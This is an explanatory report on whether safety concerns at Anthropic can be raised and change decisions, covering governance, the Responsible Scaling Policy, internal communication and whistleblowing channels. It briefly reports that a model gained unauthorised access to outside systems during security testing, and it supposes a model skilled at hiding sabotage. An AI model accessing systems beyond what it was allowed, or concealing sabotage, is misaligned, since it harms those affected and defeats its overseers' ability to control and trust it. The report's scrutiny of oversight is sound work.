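# Can safety concerns be raised and acted on inside Anthropic? Internal communication and insider testimony

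## What is Anthropic, and what would it take for a safety concern to count there?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and programming tool. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now chief executive and president. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange, after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

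In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly over safety. The founders reportedly felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take the risks of AI seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some of the former employees also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the same circle of people worried about AI, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. If this account is right, Anthropic was started by insiders who left their employer because they thought it was getting safety wrong, which raises the question of whether Anthropic's own staff can do better by staying and speaking up.

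Safety concerns at Anthropic can involve more than faulty products. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An employee's concern might be that a test was badly run, that a particular model should not be released, or that the company should not be building such models at all. A team leader can order a new test, but very few people can cancel a release, and even fewer can change the company's purpose.

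### Size and revenue

Most of Anthropic's growth is recent. Companies growing this fast often report "run-rate" revenue, which projects the sales of a short recent period over a full year. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $4 billion in July 2025, and another Fortune article published the same day (2026) put it at $47 billion in May 2026. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives a figure of more than $65 billion for July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes the latest figure from the company's own filing.

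A run rate is easy to inflate, since it can be one good month's sales multiplied by twelve. The prospectus contains actual quarterly sales to check it against, which Rijo (2026) set out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The last column below multiplies those quarterly sales by four.

| Period | Employees | Run-rate revenue | Quarterly sales × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
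| October 2022 | about 40 | – | – |
| July 2025 | – | $4bn | $5.5bn (July–September 2025) |
| First half of 2026 | 2,500 | $47bn (May) | $46.2bn (April–June) |
| July–August 2026 | over 3,000 (August) | over $65bn (July) | $67.8bn (July–September) |
| September–October 2026 | 5,300 (end of September) | about $81bn (31 October) | – |

The two measures agree fairly well. The first row with revenue looks inconsistent only because sales were rising steeply within the quarter. There is no completed quarter to compare with the $81 billion yet, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, pointed out that the filing includes both this one-month surge and a warning that growth may slow sharply.

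The headcounts are less certain. Only the 5,300 comes from the prospectus, so it is the most reliable, and Nolan's more recent "more than 5,000" is consistent with it. The 2,500 appears in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article from June 2026, but a version of it first ran in February, so the count may be several months older. "Over 3,000" in August is hard to reconcile with 5,300 at the end of September unless the company hired some two thousand people in a few weeks, and it was more likely an outdated figure. If the 2,500 was ever right, more than half of the people at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined since that count. Rapid hiring and the stock market listing may both affect how freely staff talk.

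### Who holds power

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states this purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This legal structure allows the directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify when they should, and it gives an employee who thinks they have balanced these interests badly no obvious way to challenge their decision.

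Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and sits on its board of directors, which Daniela Amodei chairs. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, as a trustee. Because a single holder can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company". Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that this status lets the company opt out of some of Nasdaq's board independence rules.

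The seven founders hold the other large block of power. A company they own holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders also get a special class of shares, with votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, reviewed the first version of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). On his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the employees' votes matter mainly when they side with the founders. An employee who disagrees with the founders about safety would do better to persuade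 the Trust, or the directors it elects, and would have to hope that they see AI safety as their job.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company first published it in September 2023 and has revised it several times. The heaviest revision, in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out what the company plans to do at given levels of AI capability and commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

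The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. Before they decide, they receive a Risk Report drafted by specialists inside the company, along with colleagues' comments on its methods and gaps. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, roughly the argument that competitors' models already pose much of the danger anyway.

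The policy also gives at least 200 employees the full Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance a version with few deletions. Anthropic says that readers of the full text will be able to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. The 200-person minimum is under 4% of Anthropic's 5,300 people. Staff can also file a formal noncompliance report, anonymously if they choose, when they think the company has broken the RSP. Staff who think the RSP itself is too weak have to raise that concern another way.

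These arrangements may soon matter more. Rijo found that Anthropic had added a sentence to its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, telling investors that it might "imminently" reach the RSP's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The policy defines this partly as progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Past the threshold, Anthropic must have at least one external reviewer examine the fuller version of a Risk Report if the public text omits too much for an outside expert to judge the report.

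### Four steps

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice hazards, report them and get them dealt with. A company can have a good safety policy and still have bad habits. Employee voice is the part of safety culture in which staff tell those with power about a problem or disagreement. Its opposite, silence, is hard to study because an office where nobody complains may have no problems, or it may have staff who are unwilling to mention them.

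Outsiders can read the RSP and the prospectus, but they depend on insider testimony to learn about Anthropic's habits. Insider testimony means statements about the company by people who work or worked there, whether named, anonymous or leaked. It includes Dario Amodei's descriptions of the culture, though he has perhaps the most reason to think well of it.

"Can people speak up at Anthropic?" is too loose a question to put to such testimony, since a yes could mean almost anything. A concern counts if it is able to affect what the company does, and to get that far it has to pass four steps:

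1. A person notices a problem.
2. That person can raise it without penalty.
3. Someone responsible for the matter gives a reasoned answer.
4. The decision can change as a result.

Noticing a safety problem depends on access to information. A researcher who never sees a model's test results cannot object to them, so it matters how many people read the full Risk Report and how much confidential information the company restricts to particular teams.

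Penalties vary in severity. An employee may fear dismissal, but also a stalled career, the loss of shares or a reputation for being difficult. In the RSP, Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to people who file noncompliance reports. Such a promise works best against penalties that leave a record, and less well against unrecorded ones, such as when a colleague quietly stops inviting someone to meetings.

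A reasoned answer addresses the argument the person made and comes from someone who had the facts. The answer can be no. A bare thank-you does not qualify, and neither does a general statement that the company takes safety seriously. Under the RSP procedure, the chief executive and the RSO receive employees' comments on a Risk Report. This has some value, but the procedure does not require either of them to reply.

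The last step deliberately requires only that the decision *can* change. Some concerns are mistaken, and others are correct but too minor to justify acting on, so a company that gave way every time would be badly run. One rejected concern therefore proves very little. The test is whether a bad enough finding would have led to a different decision.

A company can welcome safety concerns and answer them carefully without letting them affect its decisions. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer notices that a safety test on a new model ran with the wrong setting, which made the model look less able to help with cyberattacks than it is. She says so in a channel that the whole company can read. Nobody holds it against her, and her manager praises her in front of the team. The next day the head of testing sends her a careful two-page answer. He agrees about the setting, estimates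 that the error is small, and explains that a new run would take nine days. The launch is in four days. He does not know that the sales department promised the launch date to a large customer a month ago, or that the only executive able to move it has not read the exchange and would not have moved it for any test result. The model launches on time. His estimate may have been right, but the model would have launched on the same day even if the error had been ten times as large.

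The engineer in this story could truthfully tell a reporter that her company is open, treats dissenters well and has managers who answer hard questions at length. Her account would still miss the failure, because it happened in a conversation she was not part of. To find it, someone would have to ask what result would have stopped the launch and who could have stopped it.

Anthropic's existing financial commitments put far more pressure on it than one promised launch date. EconoTimes reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz thinks the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. An employee who objects to AI improving itself is therefore asking the company to give up its plan while still having to meet those commitments,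 a much larger request than a few days' delay to repeat a test.

A test that Anthropic reran because an employee asked is weak evidence that concerns can change its decisions, since rerunning a test takes little effort. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic postponed a release because of a concern from its own staff, when no law or customer required the delay.

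## How do leaders and staff talk to each other inside the company?

Most of what outsiders know about conversation inside Anthropic concerns Dario Amodei, who speaks to the whole company every two weeks and writes on Slack, a workplace messaging program, between meetings. Staff can answer him in both places, and they also keep personal Slack channels that colleagues can read.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure that Anthropic's culture is good. He explained that with 2,500 employees, he could no longer involve himself in the details of every model and product, and that working on the culture had more effect for the effort. His rough estimate covers many activities, including explaining the company's strategy and values to staff, so it doesn't show how much time he spends listening to employees.

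### The Dario Vision Quest

Employees call the all-hands meeting the Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. Amodei told Patel that he fought the name because it made him sound like someone going off to smoke peyote (a hallucinogenic cactus), but it stuck. He brings a three- or four-page document and talks for about an hour on three or four topics, which might include new models and products, the rest of the industry, or geopolitics. He tells staff what he and the other leaders think, then answers questions. Much of the company attends, in person or online.

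Journalists describe much the same meeting in religious terms. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati (2026) call it Amodei's "main pulpit" in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, a profile for the technology news site The Information. Former employees told them that Amodei gives the work a sense of historic purpose, which makes staff more loyal. Palazzolo wrote in *The Cult of Anthropic*, a newsletter for The Information, that the meetings were monthly. Every other account describes twice-monthly meetings, so either the schedule changed or the newsletter was wrong.

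Amodei argues for the DVQ by saying that a message loses something when managers pass it down a chain "six levels deep". This seems right, and it matters for safety. If he tells the whole company that a model will not ship before a certain test is finished, thousands of people hear it and know that the others heard it too. That makes it harder for a manager to skip the test.

Staff can tell Amodei much less at the meeting than he tells them. If he answers ten questions each time, he answers 260 a year, and with 5,300 employees, the average person would get to ask one question every twenty years. One good question can represent hundreds of people with the same worry, so the low number isn't damning, but it makes the choice of questions important. Amodei did not tell Patel who chooses them or whether staff can ask anonymously.

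### Slack posts and notebook channels

Amodei also has his own Slack channel. He told Patel that he comments there a lot, often in response to something he has seen at the company or a question somebody has asked. Anthropic also surveys its staff, and he writes about the worries the surveys reveal. He wants a reputation for telling employees the truth and admitting problems, without the defensive "corpo speak" that he thinks companies often need in public. Of the routes he described, only the surveys allow a worry to reach him without an employee raising it with him directly.

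He said he wouldn't use the word "essays" for what he writes to staff, but the Washington Post does. Its November 2026 article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), says he leads through "essays, long memos posted in Slack" and the DVQs. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, summarising the same article in *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), says the memos often run to tens of thousands of characters, but its summary is much more lurid than the Post's text and the figure may be inexact.

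Amodei was already known for long technical memos when he worked at OpenAI, Hagey and Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. In his last weeks there, he wrote one that divided AI companies into "market companies", which hope to do good by selling products, and "public-good companies", which do safety research and address the technology's dangers. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

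Unlike a talk, a written post lets staff reply to a particular sentence and check a year later whether he kept his word. They can also copy it and send it to a reporter, as the leaked messages show.

The fullest employee account of how Anthropic uses Slack comes from Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky that everyone at Anthropic has a notebook channel on Slack, which he compared to a personal Twitter feed inside the company. People post what they are working on, what is going well and sometimes something deliberately provocative. Someone in sales or growth can join a researcher's channel and read it.

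Avasare said that staff "can just argue with Dario" and that the company encourages them to challenge its leaders publicly. He gave the example of an employee who disagreed with something Amodei had said and, after an all-hands meeting, wrote in Amodei's notebook channel that they hadn't appreciated how he put it. A big debate followed. Avasare thinks exchanges like this build trust.

Avasare has good reasons to praise his employer in public, and his host, Rachitsky, may have had one too. The official episode page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Growth (Anthropic): "Claude is growing itself at this point"*, carries a notice that Rachitsky may be an investor in the companies he discusses. Still, Avasare's story is specific, and hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted it. He also said that he was somewhat sceptical, when he joined, about whether the company meant what it said about its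 mission.

In Avasare's story, an employee raised an objection with the chief executive in front of colleagues, who took it up. The complaint was at least partly about how Amodei had expressed himself. Avasare did not say what the subject was, how Amodei answered or whether anything changed afterwards. An objection to a planned release would be a harder test, because agreeing with it would require the company to give something up.

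Avasare said leaders also use notebooks to "scale" their views across a company that is hiring fast. He had recently posted that the growth team should be comfortable giving up some revenue to protect safety, quality and the brand. New engineers read the post and learned that Anthropic differed from their previous employers. He said that without such posts, so many new people can cause "drift" in strategy and perception.

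The mechanism favoured safety in this example, but it would work just as well for any other view a leader held, and a newcomer's well-reasoned disagreement with the leadership can look a lot like drift to leaders. Leaders' posts may also reach staff who haven't read them, through Claude. When Rachitsky suggested that notebooks supply information to the AI agents staff use, Avasare agreed that such material goes to Claude. He added that some onboarding documents carry a warning to check with a named person before editing, because Claude relies on them. Weinberg and colleagues reported that employees rely heavily on Claude to make decisions. An employee who asks Claude how the company handles some question may therefore get a leader's opinion without knowing whose it is.

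### Objecting where everyone can see

Objecting in an open channel has advantages over objecting in private. Other people with the same worry can join in, and everyone in the channel can see if a leader's reply is evasive. The exchange also stays on record, so nobody can later claim that the problem never came up.

But everyone can also see who objected, including the employee's own manager and perhaps whoever considers them for promotion two years later. Suspecting that a public argument with the chief executive might count against her can keep a new engineer quiet, even if nobody is ever punished for objecting. Avasare sees only the debates that people felt safe enough to start, so he could watch a lively argument every week without knowing how many colleagues had similar objections and kept them to themselves.

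*Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compared Amodei's style with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and encouraged staff to criticise people to their faces, including their seniors. Some critics say Dalio's method can make employees more closed off. The comparison is loose, since Amodei talked to Patel mostly about his own frankness towards staff, which doesn't show that they are frank with him.

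Candour in front of a group can also hurt people who spoke in private. Hagey and Jin reported an example from OpenAI, where Amodei wanted to keep Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, off a language model project. At a staff meeting, Amodei said one reason was that Alec Radford, the researcher whose work the project built on, did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified because he felt that two senior executives were using his preferences in their own fight. This happened years ago at another company, but an employee who tells a very candid leader something in confidence might still reasonably wonder whether the leader will repeat it.

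Staff may also struggle to get leaders' attention. Avasare called Anthropic's Slack "a whole maze" in which a person can spend a lot of time getting lost. According to Weinberg and colleagues, senior executives compare Amodei to a lighthouse that swings around the company, so that whatever the light lands on gets a lot of focus. Most things would be outside his attention at any given moment, and a well-argued post about a flawed safety test could sit in a notebook channel for a week while he focused on chips or the Pentagon.

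Amodei seems aware of a problem like this. He told Patel he worries that somebody will walk into his office with a half-page memo and give him two minutes to make a critical decision between A and B. He imagined picking B because he had to go to lunch, and only later finding out how much had depended on it. Staff wouldn't have debated that decision on Slack, because nobody outside the room would have known about it until he had made it.

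### Descriptions from leaders, staff and investors

The most quotable descriptions of Anthropic's internal talk come from people in very different positions.

| Description | Who gave it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders can be "entirely unfiltered" with staff they trust | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Patel |
| Staff "can just argue with Dario" | Amol Avasare, head of growth | Rachitsky |
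| In a Slack argument Amodei responds "in good faith as a peer" | An unnamed person close to him | Weinberg and colleagues |
| "He's more of a religious leader than he is a CEO" | An unnamed major investor | Weinberg and colleagues |
| The culture interview partly tests whether a candidate is "ready for the cult" | A hiring manager at Anthropic, texting a candidate who had been turned down | Washington Post, in Slashdot |

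The investor may have meant only that Amodei leads by ideas, although the remark sounds like an accusation of preaching. Weinberg and colleagues place it in a passage about management. Amodei leads through his writing, largely stays out of matters such as pay and reorganisations, and leaves most of the company's structure to Daniela Amodei. Investors are also poor witnesses to what happens when a junior researcher disagrees with him on Slack, because they see him mainly in investor meetings and several of them complained to the same reporters that he ignores their advice.

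The person close to Amodei is better placed to know, but is also more likely to be loyal to him. As with Avasare's story, it would help a lot to hear the same thing from someone several levels below Amodei who had lost an argument with him.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a leader can argue courteously about how to apply a belief without ever treating the belief itself as open to question. This fits quite well with what Amodei told Patel, that everyone is "on the same page about the mission" and debates how best to accomplish it. An employee who thinks a test was badly run is debating how to accomplish the mission, but one who thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models disagrees with the mission itself.

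The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos and listed some beliefs that Amodei's output has made "obvious, urgent and righteous" inside the company: that AI surpassing humans is inevitable, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. The belief in inevitability limits debate the most. If somebody is bound to build such AI, arguing that Anthropic should not build it means arguing that somebody else should, which is much less attractive to people who joined because they thought Anthropic would be more careful.

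A 2022 internal memo offers an independent check on whether Amodei tells staff what he tells everyone else about the size of the danger. The Post found the memo in court records, so Anthropic did not select it to impress a journalist. In it, Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks) would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. That is close to the 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" that he has since given in public. He appears to have been consistent on this point for years, though he wrote the memo when the company had a few dozen employees, and it is easier to be frank in a company that small than in one with five thousand people.

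Some of the agreement inside Anthropic comes from how it hires. The Post reported that Anthropic screened even back-office recruits with a culture interview, and Sing Tao Daily reported that candidates receive two of Amodei's essays to read beforehand. An engineer told Palazzolo that recruiters often question friends and former colleagues about a candidate's character. Such screening might well select for employees who care enough about AI risk to speak up about it, but it probably also turns away some people who would have questioned whether the company should exist.

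In *Notes on Anthropic*, Manthorpe, an outside journalist, describes interviewing an Anthropic researcher, Miles McCain, about AI misleading people. Afterwards, McCain mentioned that a former professor of his expected AI to improve the quality of advice enormously. Manthorpe told him he should have said so in the interview, and McCain replied, "That's not the Anthropic way." McCain may have been half joking, but Manthorpe took the remark as typical of a company where warnings come from the top and people everywhere repeat them, and where staff sometimes seem afraid of sounding too positive.

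An Anthropic employee who says that AI is dangerous is agreeing with the boss. This kind of conformity is unusual for a technology company, and it is clearly better for safety than the reverse. But saying that Anthropic is making AI more dangerous takes a different kind of courage, and none of the stories about open debate involves anyone doing that.

The screening has also not removed doubts about trust. Amodei told Patel that leaders can be unfiltered if they have "a company of people who you trust". Six months later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reported that Amodei was worried about people joining for the wrong reasons. Nolan's sources, three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The DVQ and the notebooks have evidently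 not fully prevented drift.

### How Amodei talks about rivals

The best support for Amodei's claim to be unfiltered is what he says about competitors. Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI, reported several remarks he had made to colleagues. He compared the legal battle between Sam Altman and Elon Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political committee "evil". He likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, and people inside Anthropic call its brand the "healthy alternative". In a Slack post about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, he called OpenAI "mendacious".

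The hostility goes back to the beginning. Someone who often talked to the founders in the early days described them to Weinberg and colleagues as grown adults saying Altman would bring about the end of the world, and called this "an incredibly productive rallying cry". The reporters also heard from people who had spoken to employees that some now joke that Amodei has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's Twitter handle. If this third-hand account is true, it suggests that staff can laugh at the chief executive's fixations, at least among themselves.

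Talk like this probably makes some safety concerns harder to press, because keeping up with rivals is easier to justify when they look worse. An employee who asks to delay a release by a month must show that the model is risky, and must also persuade colleagues that the risk justifies giving a month to a competitor their chief executive has likened to a cigarette maker. Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it loosened the RSP in February 2026.

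But the tobacco comparison could also help a dissenter. It implies that a company should not keep selling a product it knows is harmful, so an employee who came to believe Claude was harmful could quote Amodei back to him in his own channel.

### Secrecy

Amodei's openness with Anthropic's staff contrasts with his record at OpenAI. Colleagues there usually shared their work in companywide Slack channels and a shared code repository, but Weinberg and colleagues reported that his teams kept many of their channels and much of their code private. He often wrote memos at home on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. He feared that China, Russia or another state would hack into the company and steal its research.

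The two habits are consistent if his rule is to be candid with people he trusts and closed to everyone else. At OpenAI the trusted group was his own team. At Anthropic it is, in principle, the whole company, but for some subjects it is much smaller because Anthropic compartmentalises part of its research. Only staff who need a piece of information for their work can see it, and discussion of that research moves from public channels to private ones.

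There are sound safety reasons for this. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay critical of the company, quotes an RSP passage on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. The passage names "internal employees" among the groups Anthropic had to guard against, along with criminal hackers and corporate spies. A company that takes this seriously cannot let all 5,300 of its people read everything, even if it trusts most of them.

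The limits on speaking to outsiders are even firmer. The former employee the Post quoted asked for anonymity to avoid retaliation from the company, as did others the paper interviewed. This fear means that an employee who has lost an argument inside the company cannot easily take it elsewhere. It is not evidence that people are afraid to argue on Slack, since few employers welcome unauthorised interviews.

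Compartmentalisation most restricts discussion of the concerns that matter most. The work Anthropic has the strongest reason to restrict probably includes its most capable unreleased models and its research on the most dangerous abilities. A researcher who finds something alarming there can't post it in her notebook for the whole company to debate, and she may be breaking the rules if she mentions it at a DVQ. Colleagues on other teams can't notice the problem themselves. She can take it to the few people who share her access, one of whom is probably her manager, or file a formal report.

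## What happens when an employee files a formal safety report?

A formal report makes someone responsible for dealing with a concern, while a Slack post may never reach the right person. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists three channels for employees with AI safety concerns. An emergency alert system handles incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to do harm. A general forum collects concerns and suggestions for improving safety. An anonymous channel takes reports that the company may have broken its commitments under the RSP.

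An employee who sees a customer using Claude to attack a hospital's computers would presumably send an alert, and one who thinks a test could be better designed would use the forum. Neither has to accuse the company of anything, which probably makes these channels more comfortable to use. But Anthropic has published detailed rules only for the anonymous channel, so outsiders can't tell who must read a forum post or whether that person has to reply.

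### How Anthropic handles a noncompliance report

Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy, dated 4 December 2025, sets the rules for the anonymous channel. An employee submits a report through Navex, an outside company's platform. A case manager takes it on, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decides whether to investigate. If the report accuses the RSO, it goes to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, instead. The board of directors receives periodic updates.

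Two weeks later, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, published its first impressions in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). According to AIWI, the RSO was then Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. AIWI thought research partners and outside testing organisations could probably use the channel, although Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members.

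The RSP that took effect in July 2026 has firmer terms. Anthropic commits to "promptly investigate" the reports it receives, which seems to leave the RSO less freedom to decide that a report needs no investigation. Anthropic also promises to document its findings and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. A director who learns that the RSO has dismissed four complaints about the same team can then ask why. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

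The only deadline in the RSP is "promptly", with no set number of days for acknowledging a report, finishing an investigation or telling the reporter the result. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes a more specific policy, under which OpenAI acknowledges a report within two business days and gives an update within 30. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI also checks on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

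Anthropic's policy protects people who report a suspected breach and people who refuse to do work they reasonably believe would break the RSP. The right to refuse may be the stronger protection, since an employee can use it before anyone has investigated, and it covers her even if her reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. But Anthropic could usually give the task to someone else, so one person's refusal would rarely stop a project.

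The protections have gaps. Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside Navex, an outside reporting platform, so an employee who first argued about the problem on Slack has already revealed her identity to her colleagues. An executive judges the case. If someone punishes her for reporting, for example by denying her a promotion, the policy sends that complaint to a manager or to human resources (HR) inside the company, who may know her boss well.

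### One employee's walkthrough

In 2024, well before Anthropic published these rules, one of its employees explained on a public forum how he would file a report. He said in practice he would just post in a suitable Slack channel. Colleagues occasionally raised small compliance questions that way, and he was very confident that the company would welcome more serious ones. For restricted work, he would use a private channel, or message the team's leader if he couldn't access that channel.

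He remembered that a formal route existed but not the name of the internal link, so he searched a list until he found it, then added some alternative names to help the next person. The link led to a two-page policy and from there to the outside platform, which he could have opened on his own device or after leaving the company. The platform lets a reporter upload documents and issues a random password, so that the reporter can return to read and answer messages. He stopped at the empty text box because he had nothing to report.

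This testimony comes from someone who plainly liked his employer, but it contains details that colleagues could easily have corrected. The channel existed and a report could have gone through it, but a well-informed employee had to search for it, even when the company was a fraction of its present size.

Other people on the forum asked how anyone could complain about Dario Amodei when the alternative recipient was his sister. The employee said he would be comfortable raising a concern with either of them. He accepted that others might not be and said he would suggest adding another board member as an option. The December 2025 policy still sends complaints about the RSO to Daniela Amodei. She also sits on the board, so this satisfies the RSP's requirement that at least one board member receive any report about the RSO's conduct.

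He had no good answer for cases where only one person could have written a particular report. A random password doesn't protect that person, so the company can offer only its promise not to retaliate.

### An omitted test

Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic tests a new model and finds it surprisingly good at hiding sabotage. Three weeks later, the company publishes a Risk Report on the model that omits her test. The RSP requires a Risk Report to document the evaluations of each model in scope and their results, so she may well have found a breach of a specific clause that she can cite.

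She would first have to rule out some innocent explanations. A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so she may have run the test after that date. A model that the company uses only internally may fall outside the report's scope. She may also have read a redacted version, and the test could be in the full text.

If none of these explanations holds, she can file a report on Navex. It would normally go to the RSO, who approved the Risk Report with the chief executive. If she argued that her complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, it would go to the chief executive's sister. Both are very close to the decision she is questioning. They might still treat her fairly, but she can't know that when she decides whether to file. If only four people worked on the test, whoever handles the report may guess her name within a day.

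If the investigation confirms the employee's concern, Anthropic must take corrective action that is "appropriate and proportional". The most likely correction is an amended Risk Report. Anthropic does not tie Risk Reports to individual releases, so customers may have been using the model for weeks by then.

An employee's report is much weaker if it concerns a test that nobody ran. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it can't yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so an employee who thinks the company should have run one more test is usually criticising its judgement rather than reporting a breach.

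The same is true when Anthropic reports its evidence in full but reasons badly from it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI's effect on AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. An employee who had spotted these flaws first would have had a good argument but probably no RSP breach to report.

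### Training too fast, but within the rules

Suppose an engineer thinks Anthropic is training its models recklessly fast. He believes each new model arrives before anyone has understood the last one, and he wants the company to stop for six months. (Jacob Coxon, a former employee, has also objected to the pace of the race.) The engineer reads the whole RSP and finds that Anthropic is keeping every promise in it.

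He has no breach to report, because the RSP contains few promises about pace. Anthropic recommends that developers of very capable models make a strong argument that those models are safe, but it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan for improving its safeguards, as public goals rather than hard commitments.

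Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is if every rival at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safety measures fall short of theirs. In other circumstances it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, so it could decide to continue training without breaking its commitment.

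The company could even agree with the engineer about the danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that Anthropic can use Risk Reports to signal that it finds the industry's risk unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. If it justifies proceeding partly by comparison with rivals, it must explain how those comparisons affected its decision and what benefits it expects. The engineer could file a report if this explanation were missing, but not because he found it unconvincing.

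He also can't rely on the right to refuse work, which protects people who reasonably believe that a task would break the RSP. He knows that working on the next training run wouldn't break it, so the noncompliance policy doesn't protect him if he declines because he thinks the work immoral.

There is a decent case for keeping the channel this narrow. An investigator can establish whether a report left out a test, but whether the company is moving "too fast" is a matter of judgment, and a channel open to every disagreement about strategy would soon fill up with them. The RSO would also be an odd person to judge whether the company's whole plan is a mistake. But this means an employee with a fairly small complaint can report it anonymously and is promised an investigation, while one who thinks the company is endangering everybody has to argue in the forum or on Slack.

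### When a looser rule leaves less to report

A noncompliance report compares what the company did with what it promised, so the company can keep an action from counting as a breach by promising less. Anthropic's own list of changes to the RSP contains several examples.

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What an employee could no longer report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full reassessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model | Reassessment after six months | A gap of five months |
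| May 2025 | The security standard for riskier models excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excluded all sophisticated insiders | Weak protection against a skilled employee acting alone |
| February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in situations that depend on competitors | Training that goes ahead without those safeguards |
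| July 2026 | All regular-clearance staff receive the unredacted Risk Report | At least 200 employees receive it | Exclusion of a cleared employee from the full text |

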